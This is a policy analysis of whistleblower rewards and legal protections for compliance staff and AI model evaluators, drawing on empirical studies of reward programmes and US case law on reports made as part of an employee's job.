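A more radical proposal, the fine-insured bounty, would require developers to carry insurance against fines so that the fines could be paid. The money would go to whoever exposed the violation. The website Extinction Bounties, which promotes using these bounties against reckless AI development, acknowledges that they could lead to collusion and false accusations and discourage useful innovation.

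Fixed government payments would have some of the same problems. Two employees might exaggerate a danger to collect $278,500, although no company would stage one for that amount. The office would also have to judge whether a danger was real before anything had gone wrong, often from test results that specialists dispute. It could pay only for dangers that its own experts had reproduced. This would exclude some true warnings but suit evaluators well, because another team can check a test result.

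## Whether excluding these staff reduces reporting

Critics of exclusion rules say that regulators lose valuable tips by refusing to pay compliance and audit staff. That is true only if these staff know of violations that nobody else would report, and report fewer of them when they cannot be rewarded. Economists have studied the effect of rewards in some detail and have a rough idea of who exposes fraud, but there appears to be no study of what happens when a programme excludes compliance and audit staff.

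### Who exposes fraud

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) covers all reported frauds in large American companies between 1996 and 2004. The published version includes 216 cases, and employees exposed 17% of them, according to *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021). The media and industry regulators exposed 13% each, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%.

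It's hard to tell from these figures how much compliance and audit staff contribute. The figures count only outside accounting firms as auditors, so an internal auditor who exposed a fraud would count as an employee. The figures also depend on both who knew about a fraud and who was willing to report it. They leave out auditors who discover a fraud and stay silent, the people critics of exclusion are worried about.

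People whose job is to find fraud often aren't the ones who expose it. In a 2007 draft, Dyck and colleagues reported that people and organisations with an explicit mandate to detect fraud discovered only 35% of the cases in the study before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and slightly more than half afterwards.

Lawsuits under the False Claims Act are informative because the law doesn't exclude anyone for having a compliance job. Among the suits for which Dey and colleagues could obtain court documents, about 70% of the whistleblowers were employees. Rank-and-file staff filed about 59% of the employees' suits, middle managers 27% and senior managers 4%. Between 25% and 33% of each group's suits ended in a settlement, so rank-and-file staff did nearly as well as managers. More than half of all the suits alleged fraud against the federal health department, where a billing clerk may see the false claim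 before any auditor does.

Beri and Baker cite 2024 figures in which 62% of SEC whistleblowers were insiders and the rest were outsiders. Few award recipients have had compliance or audit duties, but the exclusion kept some of these staff from claiming, so the low number doesn't mean they have little to report.

Companies can also keep their auditors away from the worst problems. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Whistleblower Awards for Auditors are Key to Meeting OECD Guidelines* cites someone else's survey, which found that 49% of chief audit executives had been told not to audit high-risk areas. The firm represents whistleblowers, so it has an interest in the subject. If the figure is roughly right, many auditors know less than their job titles suggest, though an instruction not to audit a high-risk area is itself worth reporting.

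AI evaluators probably have more exclusive knowledge than most auditors. Many people at a hospital might notice false bills, but a model's dangerous capability may show up only in a test that a few people know how to run and interpret. Others may read the results, but most would have to trust the evaluators' account of the test.

But the evaluator may not know enough to make a case on her own. In the misreported test example, she knows the true result and what the draft report says. Someone in finance is more likely to know whether the company has used the false result to raise money, which is what would interest the SEC. Engineers would know more about the theft of a model, and monitoring staff would know more about misuse by customers. Excluding evaluators would therefore reduce reporting most in cases about test results and much less in others.

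### Larger rewards and more lawsuits

Dyck and colleagues found that the prospect of money made people significantly more likely to blow the whistle. In industries where the False Claims Act lets employees claim a reward, employees exposed 38% of frauds, compared with 18% in other industries. Part of the gap may have other causes. For example, companies that sell to the government have to follow detailed billing rules, which may make violations easier for their staff to recognise.

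Dey and colleagues avoided this problem by studying what happened when courts made rewards more generous. Their data cover 5,138 False Claims Act lawsuits from 1994 to 2012. In that period three federal appeals courts issued decisions that increased what a whistleblower could expect to gain:

- In 1994 the Ninth Circuit limited the Justice Department's power over settlements in cases it had not joined.
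- In 2002 the Eighth Circuit let whistleblowers recover more than the amount in their original complaint.
- In 2007 the Seventh Circuit allowed penalties far larger than the government's losses.

Each decision bound only the courts in its own part of the country, so Dey and colleagues could compare the change in those courts with the change over the same years in courts where the law had not changed.

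The courts with more generous rewards received 6.9% more lawsuits. The Justice Department spent 36.5% longer investigating the average case, and it joined a slightly larger share of cases. The share that ended in settlement also rose by about 3%. If larger rewards had mainly attracted baseless claims, these shares would probably have fallen. Dey and colleagues also found no drop in the share of whistleblowers who had reported internally before suing. This is evidence against the SEC's fear that rewards lead people to bypass their employers, at least for employees in general.

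Whistleblowers can often choose where to sue, but Dey and colleagues found no fall in lawsuits elsewhere, which suggests that whistleblowers weren't simply moving their cases to the more generous courts. A more important limitation here is that the decisions enlarged a reward that everyone in the data could already claim. Going from no reward to some reward could have a much bigger effect than 6.9%.

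The same study suggests why rewards work. Whistleblowers' incomes were up to 8.6% lower than those of similar colleagues, or about $6,500 a year, while the expected reward was about $140,000, enough to cover the loss for more than 21 years. An engineer on Anthropic's median pay who lost the same percentage would lose about $48,000 a year, and $140,000 would cover less than three years of that. The income figures are rough because Dey and colleagues inferred them from people's neighbourhoods.

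Rewards may also prevent fraud by making managers afraid of being reported. Chicago Booth's *Do Corporate Whistle-Blower Laws Actually Deter Fraud?* reports Heemin Lee's finding that exposure to state whistleblower reward laws cut the probability of accounting fraud by 7%, and that the SEC's programme had a similar effect. These laws also ban retaliation, so the money may not account for the whole effect. Managers who know that compliance staff can't claim a reward might fear them less, but the research did not examine this.

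Spagnolo and Nyreröd review the evidence on reward programmes in *Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers* and call it "rather encouraging". Experiments that ask people what they would do have more mixed results. *The Impact of Financial Incentives and Perceptions of Seriousness on Whistleblowing Intention* (2018) tested professional accountants, whose work is much like that of the staff the SEC excludes. A reward made them more willing to report a financial fraud to an outside authority, mainly when they thought the fraud was less serious. When they thought it was very serious, they were willing to report it with or without a reward. By contrast, *The Effect of the Dodd-Frank Act on Corporate Whistleblowing* (2014), a doctoral dissertation, found that neither a reward nor protection had a main effect on people's intention to report.

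If evaluators resemble the accountants, an exclusion rule would rarely silence someone who believes a model could kill thousands of people. It would be more likely to deter reports of problems that look technical, such as a test run with the wrong settings or a risk report that leaves out an awkward result. Those may be the reports a regulator most needs early. However, the accountants only said what they would do, and none stood to lose a job.

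### When payment puts people off

A reward can also make people less willing to report, an effect economists call *crowding out*. Someone who would have reported on principle may be put off by the money, or may stop seeing reporting as a matter of principle.

The best field evidence is Fiorin (2022), *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing*, an experiment with 2,040 employees of 151 Afghan schools. Interviewers phoned the employees and asked in confidence which colleagues had been absent from work. Fiorin offered a randomly chosen group a small payment for each absent colleague they named. He also told some employees that the education ministry might see their reports and punish the absentees, and guaranteed others that the ministry would not see theirs. The table gives the share of employees in each group who reported at least one recent absence.

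| | No reward | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Colleagues might face punishment | 15.2% | 10.4% |
| No punishment possible | 6.4% | 12.1% |

The payment reduced reporting by about a third when a report could hurt someone, and nearly doubled it when it could not. The amount was evidently large enough to interest people, since it increased reporting in the harmless case. Fiorin concludes that many employees objected to taking money for harming a colleague. In a later survey, 41.7% of respondents thought it wrong to report absences for no reward, but 69.0% had reservations about reporting them for a reward. The payments reduced reporting only in schools where most employees opposed paid reporting. They did not make the reports less accurate.

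*Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2017) presents a different result from a laboratory experiment in which employees could report a manager whose misconduct helped the firm at the public's expense. Rewards made employees significantly more likely to report and did not substantially crowd out their other motives.

*The Hidden Costs of Whistleblower Protection* (Wallmeier, 2023) presents both findings in its review of earlier work, and Beri and Baker cite it when they describe the evidence on crowding out as conflicting. The findings may conflict less than they appear to, because the experiments put people in very different positions. Fiorin's subjects had to name someone they worked with every day, often in a small and close community. The laboratory subjects were students who reported a stranger, and the most harm they could do was reduce that person's earnings from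 the experiment.

An AI evaluator's position shares features of both. As in the laboratory, she would be reporting a company for endangering the public. But her report would also name her manager, and a large penalty could reduce the value of her colleagues' shares. The industry is small enough that many of them would hear about the report.

The size of the reward may matter too. Fiorin's payments were worth a few hours of work, and he doesn't rule out that much larger ones would have increased reporting. A 10% share of California's maximum penalty under SB 53 is about nine weeks' pay at the Anthropic median for engineers. If the chance of receiving it is 10%, its expected value is about one week's pay. Such a reward could offend people who dislike the idea of being paid to report, while doing little for those who can't afford to report. The SEC's largest awards would be much harder to dismiss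 as too small to matter.

### What whistleblowers' motives can't show

Of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's 30 famous cases, 27% had a financial motive, far fewer than had a moral one. But as Beri and Baker point out, the sample can't support the conclusion that money matters little, and therefore that excluding someone from a reward does little harm.

Only four of the 30 used a legal process that could have led to a reward, and most of the others had no reward to motivate them. Because everyone in the sample reported, it is poor evidence of whether rewards bring in people who would otherwise stay silent. To measure that effect, one would need to know how many of the people who discovered wrongdoing and kept quiet would have spoken for $1 million.

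The motives also overlap. Beri and Baker found only one whistleblower who might have been motivated solely by money, Harry Markopolos, who reported Bernard Madoff's Ponzi scheme. They also cite a study of pharmaceutical whistleblowers who had sued under the False Claims Act and so could claim a share of any money recovered. Those whistleblowers gave integrity, justice and altruism as their main reasons. But a person can report on principle and still need the money to afford to do so, so rewards may still have made a difference.

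Beri and Baker count a financial motive as "internal" if the employer might provide the benefit, such as when an auditor can expect to gain from uncovering wrongdoing. This describes an auditor's job fairly well at a well-run company, but poorly when the people who decide her bonus are the ones who did wrong.

### No direct test of exclusion

A direct test would compare reporting by excluded staff with reporting by eligible colleagues who had similar information, or reporting before and after a programme changed its rule. Both comparisons are difficult with the SEC's programme. It keeps whistleblowers' identities confidential, which hinders the first, and it has excluded compliance and audit staff since its rules took effect in 2011, so there is no earlier period for the second.

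Two other programmes could provide better evidence. Court documents in False Claims Act cases often describe the whistleblower's job. Dey and colleagues used them to sort whistleblowers by rank, and someone could use the same records to count those in compliance and audit. If their share were far higher than among SEC award recipients in the first decade, when it was roughly 3%, that would suggest the SEC's exclusion had an effect, though the two programmes attract different cases. FinCEN could also compare tips from compliance staff before and after its proposed waiting period takes effect, but with so few tips a year, it would need a long time to detect anything but a large change.

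The closest evidence so far comes from studies of related questions. Dey and colleagues cite Xu and Ziegenfuss (2008), which found that internal auditors were more likely to report wrongdoing when their employer rewarded reporting. This undermines the idea that auditors will report regardless of money because reporting is their job. But an auditor might feel differently about a government payment for reporting outside the company.

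Another experiment tested the effect of offering a reward for which the whistleblower doesn't qualify. *Financial Awards Can Actually Discourage Whistleblowers* (Hellegaard, 2017) describes the work of Berger, Perreault and Wainberg, whose participants included auditors and accountants. They read about an employee who discovers a fraud by a superior, and judged how likely the employee was to report it to a hotline. They thought prompt reporting was less likely when a programme offered rewards only for frauds above a minimum size and this fraud was too small. Wainberg explains that mentioning money turns a question of right and wrong into a calculation of costs and benefits, which leaves only the costs if the employee can't get the reward.

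By this reasoning, excluded staff could be less likely to report than if the programme didn't exist. A compliance officer who hears that colleagues can earn millions for the same information might conclude that the government doesn't value hers. But exclusion gives people less reason to wait than a minimum does, because a fraud can grow past the minimum, while a person's job usually stays the same. The participants were also predicting someone else's behaviour, so the experiment only modestly supports the argument against exclusion.

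A rough calculation shows how much depends on the missing evidence. Let a be the share of all reports that would come from excluded staff if the programme paid nobody, and let k be the factor by which a reward multiplies reporting. If the programme pays everyone, it receives k reports for every one it would receive without rewards. If it excludes these staff, it receives

a + (1 − a)·k

The table uses a guess of 60% for a, which might be plausible for reports about AI test results. Its figures also depend on the assumption that excluded staff would respond to a reward as the people in each study did.

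| Source of the estimate | Effect of the reward on reporting | Effect of the exclusion on total reports |
|---|---|---|
| Larger rewards in False Claims Act cases | Up 7% | Down 4% |
| Industries with and without such rewards | Up 111% | Down 32% |
| Afghan schools, where colleagues might face punishment | Down 32% | Up 28% |

An exclusion could therefore reduce a programme's reports by a third, make almost no difference or even increase them. The Afghan result is the least relevant to a programme that pays large sums for reports about companies, so a loss is more likely than a gain. The 7% figure is probably too low, because it measures the effect of increasing rewards that already existed. It is reasonable to expect a loss between the first two rows, but nobody has measured one.

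### Holding back what they are paid to find

*Whistleblowing* (Bigus and Momsen, 2023), a survey of the economic theory, finds that rewards strengthen the incentive to expose misconduct but may have unwanted side effects. *A Theory of Whistleblower Rewards* (Givati, 2015) implies that evaluators should get larger rewards than most people, because they have more to lose by reporting.

Heyes and Kapur (2009) showed that the best policy also depends on why people report, which Beri and Baker cite as a reason to study motives. An evaluator who would feel too guilty to stay silent will report regardless of the reward, while one who wants to prevent a disaster will care most about whether the office acts quickly. Excluding these staff from rewards would lose only reports from those who would come forward with a reward but not without one, and nobody knows how many evaluators are in that group.

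The main theoretical argument for exclusion is that paid monitors might hold back their findings to collect a larger reward. An internal auditor who finds a small fraud is supposed to tell her employer, who would probably stop it. If she instead kept quiet while the fraud grew and then reported it outside the company, the penalty would be larger, and so would her share of it.

There is some evidence that rewards affect when people report fraud. *Making Crime Pay* (Scheetz and Wall, 2019) used experiments and interviews to study when people would report a fraud to the SEC. Managers who knew about the rewards tended to delay if the fraud was too small to qualify for one. Accountants were more cautious and wanted to see first whether internal reporting worked. Sixteen participants said they would never report, apparently because they feared retaliation or losing their jobs.

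Some real whistleblowers have waited too. Scheetz and Wall note that the SEC reduced two of its largest awards, of $30 million in 2014 and $83 million in 2018, because the whistleblowers had delayed unreasonably. They still received enormous sums, so the penalty for delay may not discourage everyone. But percentage rewards can tempt anyone who discovers a growing fraud to wait, and excluding auditors removes that temptation only for auditors.

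A whistleblower who waits also risks losing her reward to a colleague who reports first. Dey and colleagues' result on internal reporting is reassuring, since we would expect people who were saving up their findings to stop telling their employers. But the study doesn't separate auditors from other staff, and it couldn't include people who found something and told nobody.

Excluding auditors from rewards may also make it easier for managers to buy their silence. A manager who has committed fraud can offer a promotion, a bonus or an easier life to the auditor who discovers it. If she could earn $1 million by reporting the fraud, the manager would have to offer her much more than if she were excluded. Wallmeier describes a theoretical model by Felli and Hortala-Vallve (2016) in which rewards for whistleblowing can prevent this kind of collusion, as well as blackmail, between supervisors and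 employees.

AI evaluators could be tempted to keep quiet about an error in a draft and report it as a violation once the company publishes it, since SB 53 imposes no penalty for a false statement before then. Waiting longer after publication wouldn't increase the reward the way it does in a growing fraud, because the maximum penalty is the same however long the statement stays up.

An employee who stayed silent about a problem in the hope of a later reward would have little to gain at current penalty levels. With a 10% chance of payment, even a 30% share of the penalty would be worth less than three weeks' pay at the Anthropic median. If her silence created more than about a 5% chance of losing a year's pay, her expected loss would exceed her expected reward. Test results are usually recorded, so the company could find out that she had known. With penalties on the scale of the EU's, the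 expected reward would be much larger.

The risk that evaluators will withhold findings is therefore a reason to worry about offering them large rewards, but a weak reason to exclude them altogether. The car-safety programme deals with this risk more directly. It normally requires whistleblowers to report internally before they can claim a reward, and an evaluator who has already told her manager about a finding isn't hiding it from the company.

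### Evaluators who cannot stop a release

The SEC's wish to let companies deal with violations internally makes most sense when the person who finds a problem can get it fixed. If a compliance officer has the authority to block a transaction, blocking it is better than going to a regulator, but a reward might tempt her to go to the regulator instead.

Evaluators often lack that authority. The evaluator in the example can record the correct result and explain it to her manager, but she can't stop the release or rewrite the public report. Once her manager has refused, she can do little more internally unless someone above him takes her side. Many compliance officers are in the same position, so the two roles differ only in degree. The difference is greater at an AI company where the executives who would hear her appeal also approve the release.

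An evaluator may also have no legal duty to report to anyone outside her employer. American law requires the outside auditor of a listed company to report illegal acts it discovers to the company's management or board, and in some cases the matter must go on to the SEC. It would make little sense to pay the auditor extra for what the law already requires. AI laws such as SB 53 place their reporting duties on the developer, not on individual evaluators. Excluding an evaluator from a reward because reporting is her job would treat her as having a duty to report externally, when she may only have a duty to report to her employer.

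Wallmeier notes that Schmolke and Utikal (2018) tested rewards, fines for staying silent and simple commands to report in a laboratory, and that all three increased reporting. A legislature that didn't want to pay evaluators could therefore require them to report serious dangers. But an evaluator who already feared dismissal for reporting would then also have to fear a fine for staying silent. If the law neither pays her nor requires her to report, though, her decision depends entirely on her conscience and whether she can afford to lose her job.

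A better argument for excluding evaluators is that companies have to trust them. An evaluator needs access to unreleased models, failed tests and colleagues who will admit mistakes. People may tell her less if they know she could earn millions by reporting them. Auditors face the same difficulty, but they often have a legal right to see the records. Most AI evaluators, particularly outside ones, see only what the company chooses to show them.

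Wallmeier's own experiment gives some reason to take this seriously, although it tested protection, not rewards. A manager could embezzle money, an employee could report it, and the two then played a game in which both did better if the manager trusted the employee. Protecting the employee led to more honest reports and less embezzlement, but also to more false reports. When the employee had both anonymity and immunity from punishment, cooperation fell significantly.

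In Wallmeier's account, cooperation fell because managers lost a way to test loyalty. They had learned whom they could trust by seeing who stayed silent about their embezzlement, but strong protection deterred most of it. The public has little interest in preserving this kind of trust, since an evaluator who earns an AI company's trust by overlooking a misreported result is wrong for the job.

Ordinary professional trust is worth more than a reward, and offering a reward could damage it. Excluding evaluators from rewards would protect that trust only in part, because they can still report to a regulator without being paid. A company that fears outside reports has a reason to restrict what evaluators see whether or not they would be paid for reporting.

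## Whether reports made as part of the job are protected

If an AI company fires an evaluator for warning about a dangerous model, it may argue that giving the warning was part of her job and that the law doesn't protect such "duty speech". American courts have accepted this argument under some laws and rejected it under others.

The company may also argue that the evaluator told only her manager and never went to the government. This is separate from the argument that reporting was part of her job, since it applies equally to an engineer with no safety duties. But evaluators will often face both arguments, because their job is to report to people inside the company.

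### Government employees

The best-known case about speech made as part of a job is *Garcetti v. Ceballos*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2006. Richard Ceballos, a Los Angeles prosecutor, concluded that an affidavit used to obtain a search warrant contained serious misrepresentations, and he wrote a memo recommending that his office drop the case. His superiors continued the prosecution, and he said they then moved him to another courthouse and denied him a promotion. The Court held 5–4 that the First Amendment did not protect the memo, because he had written it as part of his official duties.

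The First Amendment doesn't restrain private employers, so *Garcetti* doesn't directly affect an evaluator at an AI company, but employers have asked courts to apply its limit to whistleblower statutes. Justice Stevens objected in dissent that the ruling encouraged employees to go public before talking to their superiors.

Federal staff faced a similar limit under the Whistleblower Protection Act. In *Willis v. Department of Agriculture* (1998), a government conservationist had inspected farms and reported that some were violating their conservation plans. His superiors reversed some of his findings, and he alleged retaliation. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for these cases, held that he had made no protected disclosure, because inspecting farms and reporting on them was his job.

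Federal employees whose duties included making a disclosure were protected only if they made it outside the normal channels, according to the Merit Systems Protection Board's *Whistleblower Protections for Federal Employees*, written before Congress changed this rule. An inspector who reported a problem through the normal channels therefore had less protection than one who went around them.

The Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act of 2012 removed this exclusion but made employees who reported in the normal course of their duties prove that the agency had acted in reprisal. In 2017 Congress limited that extra requirement to employees whose main function is to regularly investigate and disclose wrongdoing. It probably applies to an agency auditor but not to someone who tests AI models for a federal agency, because the tester investigates what models can do, not whether anyone has done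 wrong.

### Managers and compliance staff

Some courts apply a "manager rule", drawn mainly from wage law, that denies protection to employees who handle complaints or legal compliance when they report problems as part of that job. In *McKenzie v. Renberg's* (1996), a personnel director responsible for compliance with wage laws told her company's president and its lawyer about possible overtime violations. The company fired her about two weeks later. The Tenth Circuit ruled against her because she had only done her job. To be protected, she would have had to step outside her role and take a position against the company.

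The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, declined to adopt this as a fixed rule in *Rosenfield v. GlobalTranz* (2015). It treats a manager's duties as part of the context in deciding whether the employer should have understood that she was making a complaint.

Courts have been less willing to apply the manager rule in discrimination law. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act protects anyone who "has opposed" an unlawful employment practice (Congressional Research Service, *Compilation of Federal Whistleblower Protection Statutes*, 2026), and this wording makes no exception for people whose job is to oppose such practices. In *DeMasters v. Carilion Clinic* (2015), an employer fired an employee assistance programme counsellor who had helped a worker complain of sexual harassment, partly because the counsellor had not taken the employer's side. The Fourth Circuit held that Title VII has no manager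 rule, and the Eleventh Circuit agreed in *Patterson v. Georgia Pacific* (2022).

The False Claims Act protects employees from retaliation only if the employer knew they were trying to expose or stop fraud on the government. Some courts require clearer notice from employees whose job is to look for fraud. In *Robertson v. Bell Helicopter* (1994), a contract administrator questioned charges to the government that his job required him to check. He lost in the Fifth Circuit, partly because he had never called the charges illegal.

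Julie Reed, the plaintiff in *Reed v. KeyPoint Government Solutions* (2019), had a job closer to an evaluator's. She was a senior quality control analyst at a company that ran background checks for the government. She reported that investigators weren't doing the checks properly, and the company dismissed her. The Tenth Circuit rejected her retaliation claim because reporting such problems to her superiors was her job, so her reports didn't put the company on notice that she was trying to stop fraud.

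This rule is hard to justify when an employee reports internally. *False Claims Act Retaliation in 2021* (Ellis, Laborda Nelson and Fuqua, 2021) reports that almost all employees who become whistleblowers under the Act first take the problem to management or human resources. Doing so can protect an ordinary employee but may not protect a quality analyst who reports the same problem. Congress widened the Act in 2009 to protect "other efforts to stop" violations, and some judges have since doubted whether the stricter notice requirement still applies.

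Tribunals have mostly refused to exclude reports made as part of the job from protection under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Zuckerman Law's *Whistleblower Rewards and Protections Wiki* lists what an employee must prove, which is that they engaged in protected activity, that the company knew about it, and that it was connected to an unfavourable personnel action. In *Robinson v. Morgan Stanley* (2010), which involved an internal auditor, the Labor Department's review board found nothing in the Act that required a report to fall outside the employee's assigned duties. A federal court in Connecticut reached the same conclusion in *Barker v. UBS* (2012). But Sarbanes-Oxley mainly concerns fraud at companies with publicly traded securities, so it covers little of what an AI evaluator reports.

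### Two nuclear inspectors

Quality inspectors at nuclear plants do the work that most resembles model evaluation. They compare a weld with a written specification, much as an evaluator compares a model's test results with a written threshold, and a bad result delays their employer's work and costs it money. In 1984 two federal appeals courts disagreed about whether the law protected inspectors' routine reports.

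Robert Mackowiak inspected welds for University Nuclear Systems, a subcontractor at a plant under construction in Richland, Washington. When he found a faulty item, he had to put a red tag on it and file a report, and work could not resume until the company's engineers had resolved the problem. In September 1981 he also described quality problems to investigators from the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), who met him at his home.

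In October, on the day the NRC discussed the allegations with the company, managers gave Mackowiak a written warning about his attitude and changed his shift. In December he filed a report about possible falsification of records, and the NRC later found noncompliance on that matter. The company laid him off in January 1982, citing his "attitudinal problems", but kept less senior inspectors. It never disputed his technical ability, and his manager wrote him a strong letter of recommendation.

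In 1984, the Energy Reorganization Act protected people who took part in a proceeding under the nuclear laws or "any other action to carry out the purposes" of those laws, but it did not mention reports to an employer. The Ninth Circuit nevertheless held in *Mackowiak v. University Nuclear Systems Inc* (1984) that the Act protected inspectors' internal complaints about safety and quality. Nuclear Regulatory Commission regulations required companies to give inspectors enough authority and freedom to identify problems, and the court reasoned that this system could not work if companies could fire inspectors for doing so.

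The company complained that it would have to keep "abrasive, insolent, and arrogant" inspectors. The court answered that employers could not fire inspectors "because they do their jobs too well".

Charles Atchison did similar work for Brown & Root at the Comanche Peak plant in Texas. The Fifth Circuit's *Brown & Root, Inc. v. Donovan* (1984) turns on three episodes from the spring of 1982:

- He reported faulty welds near the ones he was supposed to inspect. A superior thought he had exceeded his job, but a reinspection confirmed some of the defects.
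- He and three others mapped defects in another set of welds. The same superior thought they had found too many and removed him from the team. It later emerged that this superior had ordered the wrong inspection standard.
- He drafted a report that some of the plant owner's inspectors were not properly qualified, and left it for a superior with a note offering to discuss it. Two managers took this as an attempt to bargain for a promotion.

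The company then fired him because, in the superior's words, "he refuses to limit his scope of responsibility". An administrative law judge found that the company fired him for his reports and that he had made them in good faith. But she also found that he had lied on his job application and was a thoroughly unreliable witness.

The Fifth Circuit held that the Act did not protect him because his reports never involved a government body. It read "any other action" to mean something like the formal proceedings listed before it, and noted that the mine safety law, unlike the nuclear statute, expressly protected complaints to a mine's operator. It also worried that there was "no principled way" to limit the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, since protecting inspectors' internal reports would seem to protect any engineer or architect who disagreed with the company about something that affected plant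 safety.

The Fifth Circuit had the better reading of the statute's wording, but its rule gave inspectors a poor incentive. Atchison would have had a much stronger claim if he had taken his findings to the NRC before filing the reports his job required. The court thought that penalties for managers who failed to report safety violations would help make up for this. An evaluator's manager may face no such personal penalty under AI laws such as SB 53.

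### What Congress changed

The Department of Labor's *Nuclear and Environmental Whistleblower Digest* (2015) records that the Labor Secretary accepted the Fifth Circuit's rule for cases arising in that circuit until Congress amended the law. So for several years, an inspector's protection depended on where the plant was. The Energy Policy Act of 1992 ended this by expressly protecting employees who notify their employer of an alleged violation of the nuclear laws. The amendment applies to all employees, so no one has to decide who counts as an inspector.

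According to the Department of Labor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's position is that it can also take enforcement action against an employer that punishes nuclear quality assurance staff for protected activity, even if the Labor Department has not found a violation.

But nuclear employees can still lose if a court regards their report as a difference of opinion. Proskauer's *Sanders v. Energy Northwest* (2016) describes a maintenance manager who said his plant fired him for objecting to the severity level it had given to a problem reported by other employees. The Ninth Circuit ruled against him because his objection wasn't closely enough connected to a "concrete, ongoing safety concern", according to Pillsbury's *Ninth Circuit Affirms that ERA Protected Activity Must Have* (2016).

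The dissenting judge in *David Sanders v. Energy Northwest* argued that the statute did not require a concrete and ongoing concern and that the majority had failed to follow *Mackowiak*. He also relied on *Bechtel Construction Company v. Secretary of Labor* (1995), in which the Eleventh Circuit ruled for a worker at a Florida nuclear plant who had questioned how his employer was handling a risk it already knew about.

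*Sanders* would worry evaluators if courts applied its reasoning to AI, because many of their disputes are about severity. If an evaluator and her company agree on a test result, and she objects only that the company called the risk "moderate" rather than "high", her objection looks a lot like Sanders's. She would be in a stronger position if the company had misstated the result itself.

### Wording that protects job duties

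Legislators can prevent these disputes by stating that a report made as part of the job is protected, as several laws already do. The federal texts in the table come from the Congressional Research Service's compilation and from the U.S. Code's *Title 31—Money and Finance § 5323*, which contains the anti-money-laundering provisions. The state text comes from the California Labor Code's *Section 1102.5* (2024).

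| Law | Wording on job duties | What the employee can report |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer Product Safety Act, as amended in 2008 | "in the ordinary course of the employee's duties" | Violations of product safety laws |
| Stimulus law of 2009 | "in the ordinary course of an employee's duties" | Violations, gross waste or mismanagement, abuse of authority, and substantial and specific dangers, all connected with stimulus money |
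| Consumer finance provisions of the Dodd-Frank Act, 2010 | "in the ordinary course of the duties of the employee" | Violations of consumer finance laws |
| Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020 | "including as part of the job duties" | Violations of money-laundering and sanctions laws |
| California Labor Code section 1102.5 | "regardless of whether disclosing the information is part of the employee's job duties" | Violations of any federal, state or local law or regulation |

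The stimulus law is the most useful model for AI safety staff because it is the only one of the five laws that protects both reports made as part of the job and warnings about dangers that are not illegal. It applied only to employers that received stimulus money.

California's wording took effect in January 2014, according to Work Lawyers' *Labor Code § 1102.5, California’s Whistleblower Retaliation Law*. Advocate's *This is not a race* notes that many California courts had already protected reports made as part of the job, so the amendment partly confirmed existing law. But employees can now rely on the statute instead of asking a court to follow earlier decisions.

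The money-laundering clause has a gap, because the Act's ban on retaliation does not apply to employers covered by two older laws on federally insured banks and credit unions. FinCEN points out that those laws have their own protections, but they cover reports to government agencies, not warnings to an employer. The clause may therefore not protect a compliance officer at an insured bank who warns her boss, even though it seems to describe her.

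An AI company isn't an insured bank, so the clause would cover the monitoring analyst with the sanctioned customer. The Act would protect her as soon as she told her supervisor, even though FinCEN proposes to make her wait before she could earn a reward. If the company retaliated, she could recover double back pay, and she could still sue in court even if her contract had an arbitration clause.

Ganz and Koch recommend that AI whistleblower laws protect duty speech "without heightened scrutiny". This would rule out the extra proof that federal investigators must offer and the clearer notice that some courts require under the False Claims Act. Without that phrase, a court could accept that an evaluator's routine reports are protected in principle but still make her case harder to prove than anyone else's.

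### Managing people whose job is to report

Employers can still reasonably share the Fifth Circuit's worry. An evaluator may write dozens of test reports a year, and some evaluators will be careless, slow or difficult to work with. If the law protected every report, a company might fear that it could never dismiss an evaluator.

Even with a job-duties clause, most test reports would not be protected. The clause only prevents an employer from arguing that a report doesn't qualify because making it was part of the employee's job. The report must still disclose something the statute covers, such as a violation of law. An evaluator who records that a model answered 42% of chemistry questions correctly has disclosed no violation.

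Ganz and Koch would protect disclosures that a reasonable person with similar expertise would believe, so an accusation based on an obviously broken test would not qualify.

A protected report doesn't prevent an employee from being dismissed for other reasons. Under the two-step test that Ganz and Koch recommend, she can win even if the report wasn't the main reason for her dismissal, but not if the employer shows by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. That standard is higher than "more likely than not" but lower than the "beyond reasonable doubt" of criminal trials.

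*Mackowiak* shows how a court can distinguish a report from bad behaviour, although it used an older test that was easier for employers to meet. The Labor Secretary had ruled that the company would have fired Mackowiak anyway. The Ninth Circuit sent the case back because nobody had determined how much of his "bad attitude" was simply persistent inspection. The law probably did not protect him when he red-tagged a tool store without authority, but his report of possible falsification seemed to be a legitimate part of his duties.

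Even before the Fifth Circuit ruled, the Labor Secretary had refused to reinstate Atchison because he had repeatedly lied about his qualifications. A whistleblower can therefore lose part of the remedy through their own misconduct.

California uses the stricter two-step test. In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022), a salesman said he had reported his supervisor for ordering staff to mistint slow-selling paint so that the company would not have to buy it back. The company said it fired him for missing his sales targets. The California Supreme Court held that he did not have to prove this explanation was false, because a dismissal can have both a lawful and an unlawful reason. The company would still win if it proved that it would have fired him for his sales record alone. In *Murray v. UBS* (2024), the US Supreme Court similarly held that a Sarbanes-Oxley whistleblower need not prove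 that the employer intended to retaliate.

The test is harder on companies that employ evaluators than on most others. Courts often infer a connection when a dismissal closely follows a report, and the stimulus law expressly allowed employees to rely on timing. The timing is suspicious when a salesman is dismissed a week after the only report of wrongdoing he has made in his career. An evaluator who regularly reports possible violations will have made a report shortly before any dismissal, so the timing is much weaker evidence of a connection.

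Ganz and Koch would go further and presume retaliation whenever an employer punishes someone within 90 days of protected activity. An evaluator who makes a protected report every three months would almost always be within that period, so the company would have to justify nearly every dismissal or demotion on her team. Legislators could reduce this burden by applying the presumption only when the employee had raised a specific objection that a manager rejected. This would still protect evaluators reasonably well, since companies have little reason to punish them for reports that management accepted.

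A company can also prepare for the test. It could have a second team rerun a sample of each evaluator's tests, record errors when it finds them, and treat evaluators with similar records alike. If it then dismissed an evaluator whose results often failed to reproduce, it would have good evidence that it would have dismissed her even without her report. Its case would be much weaker if her manager began collecting complaints about her only after she objected to a release. The high standard of proof will sometimes let a poor evaluator keep her job or win compensation, but careful records would make that rarer.

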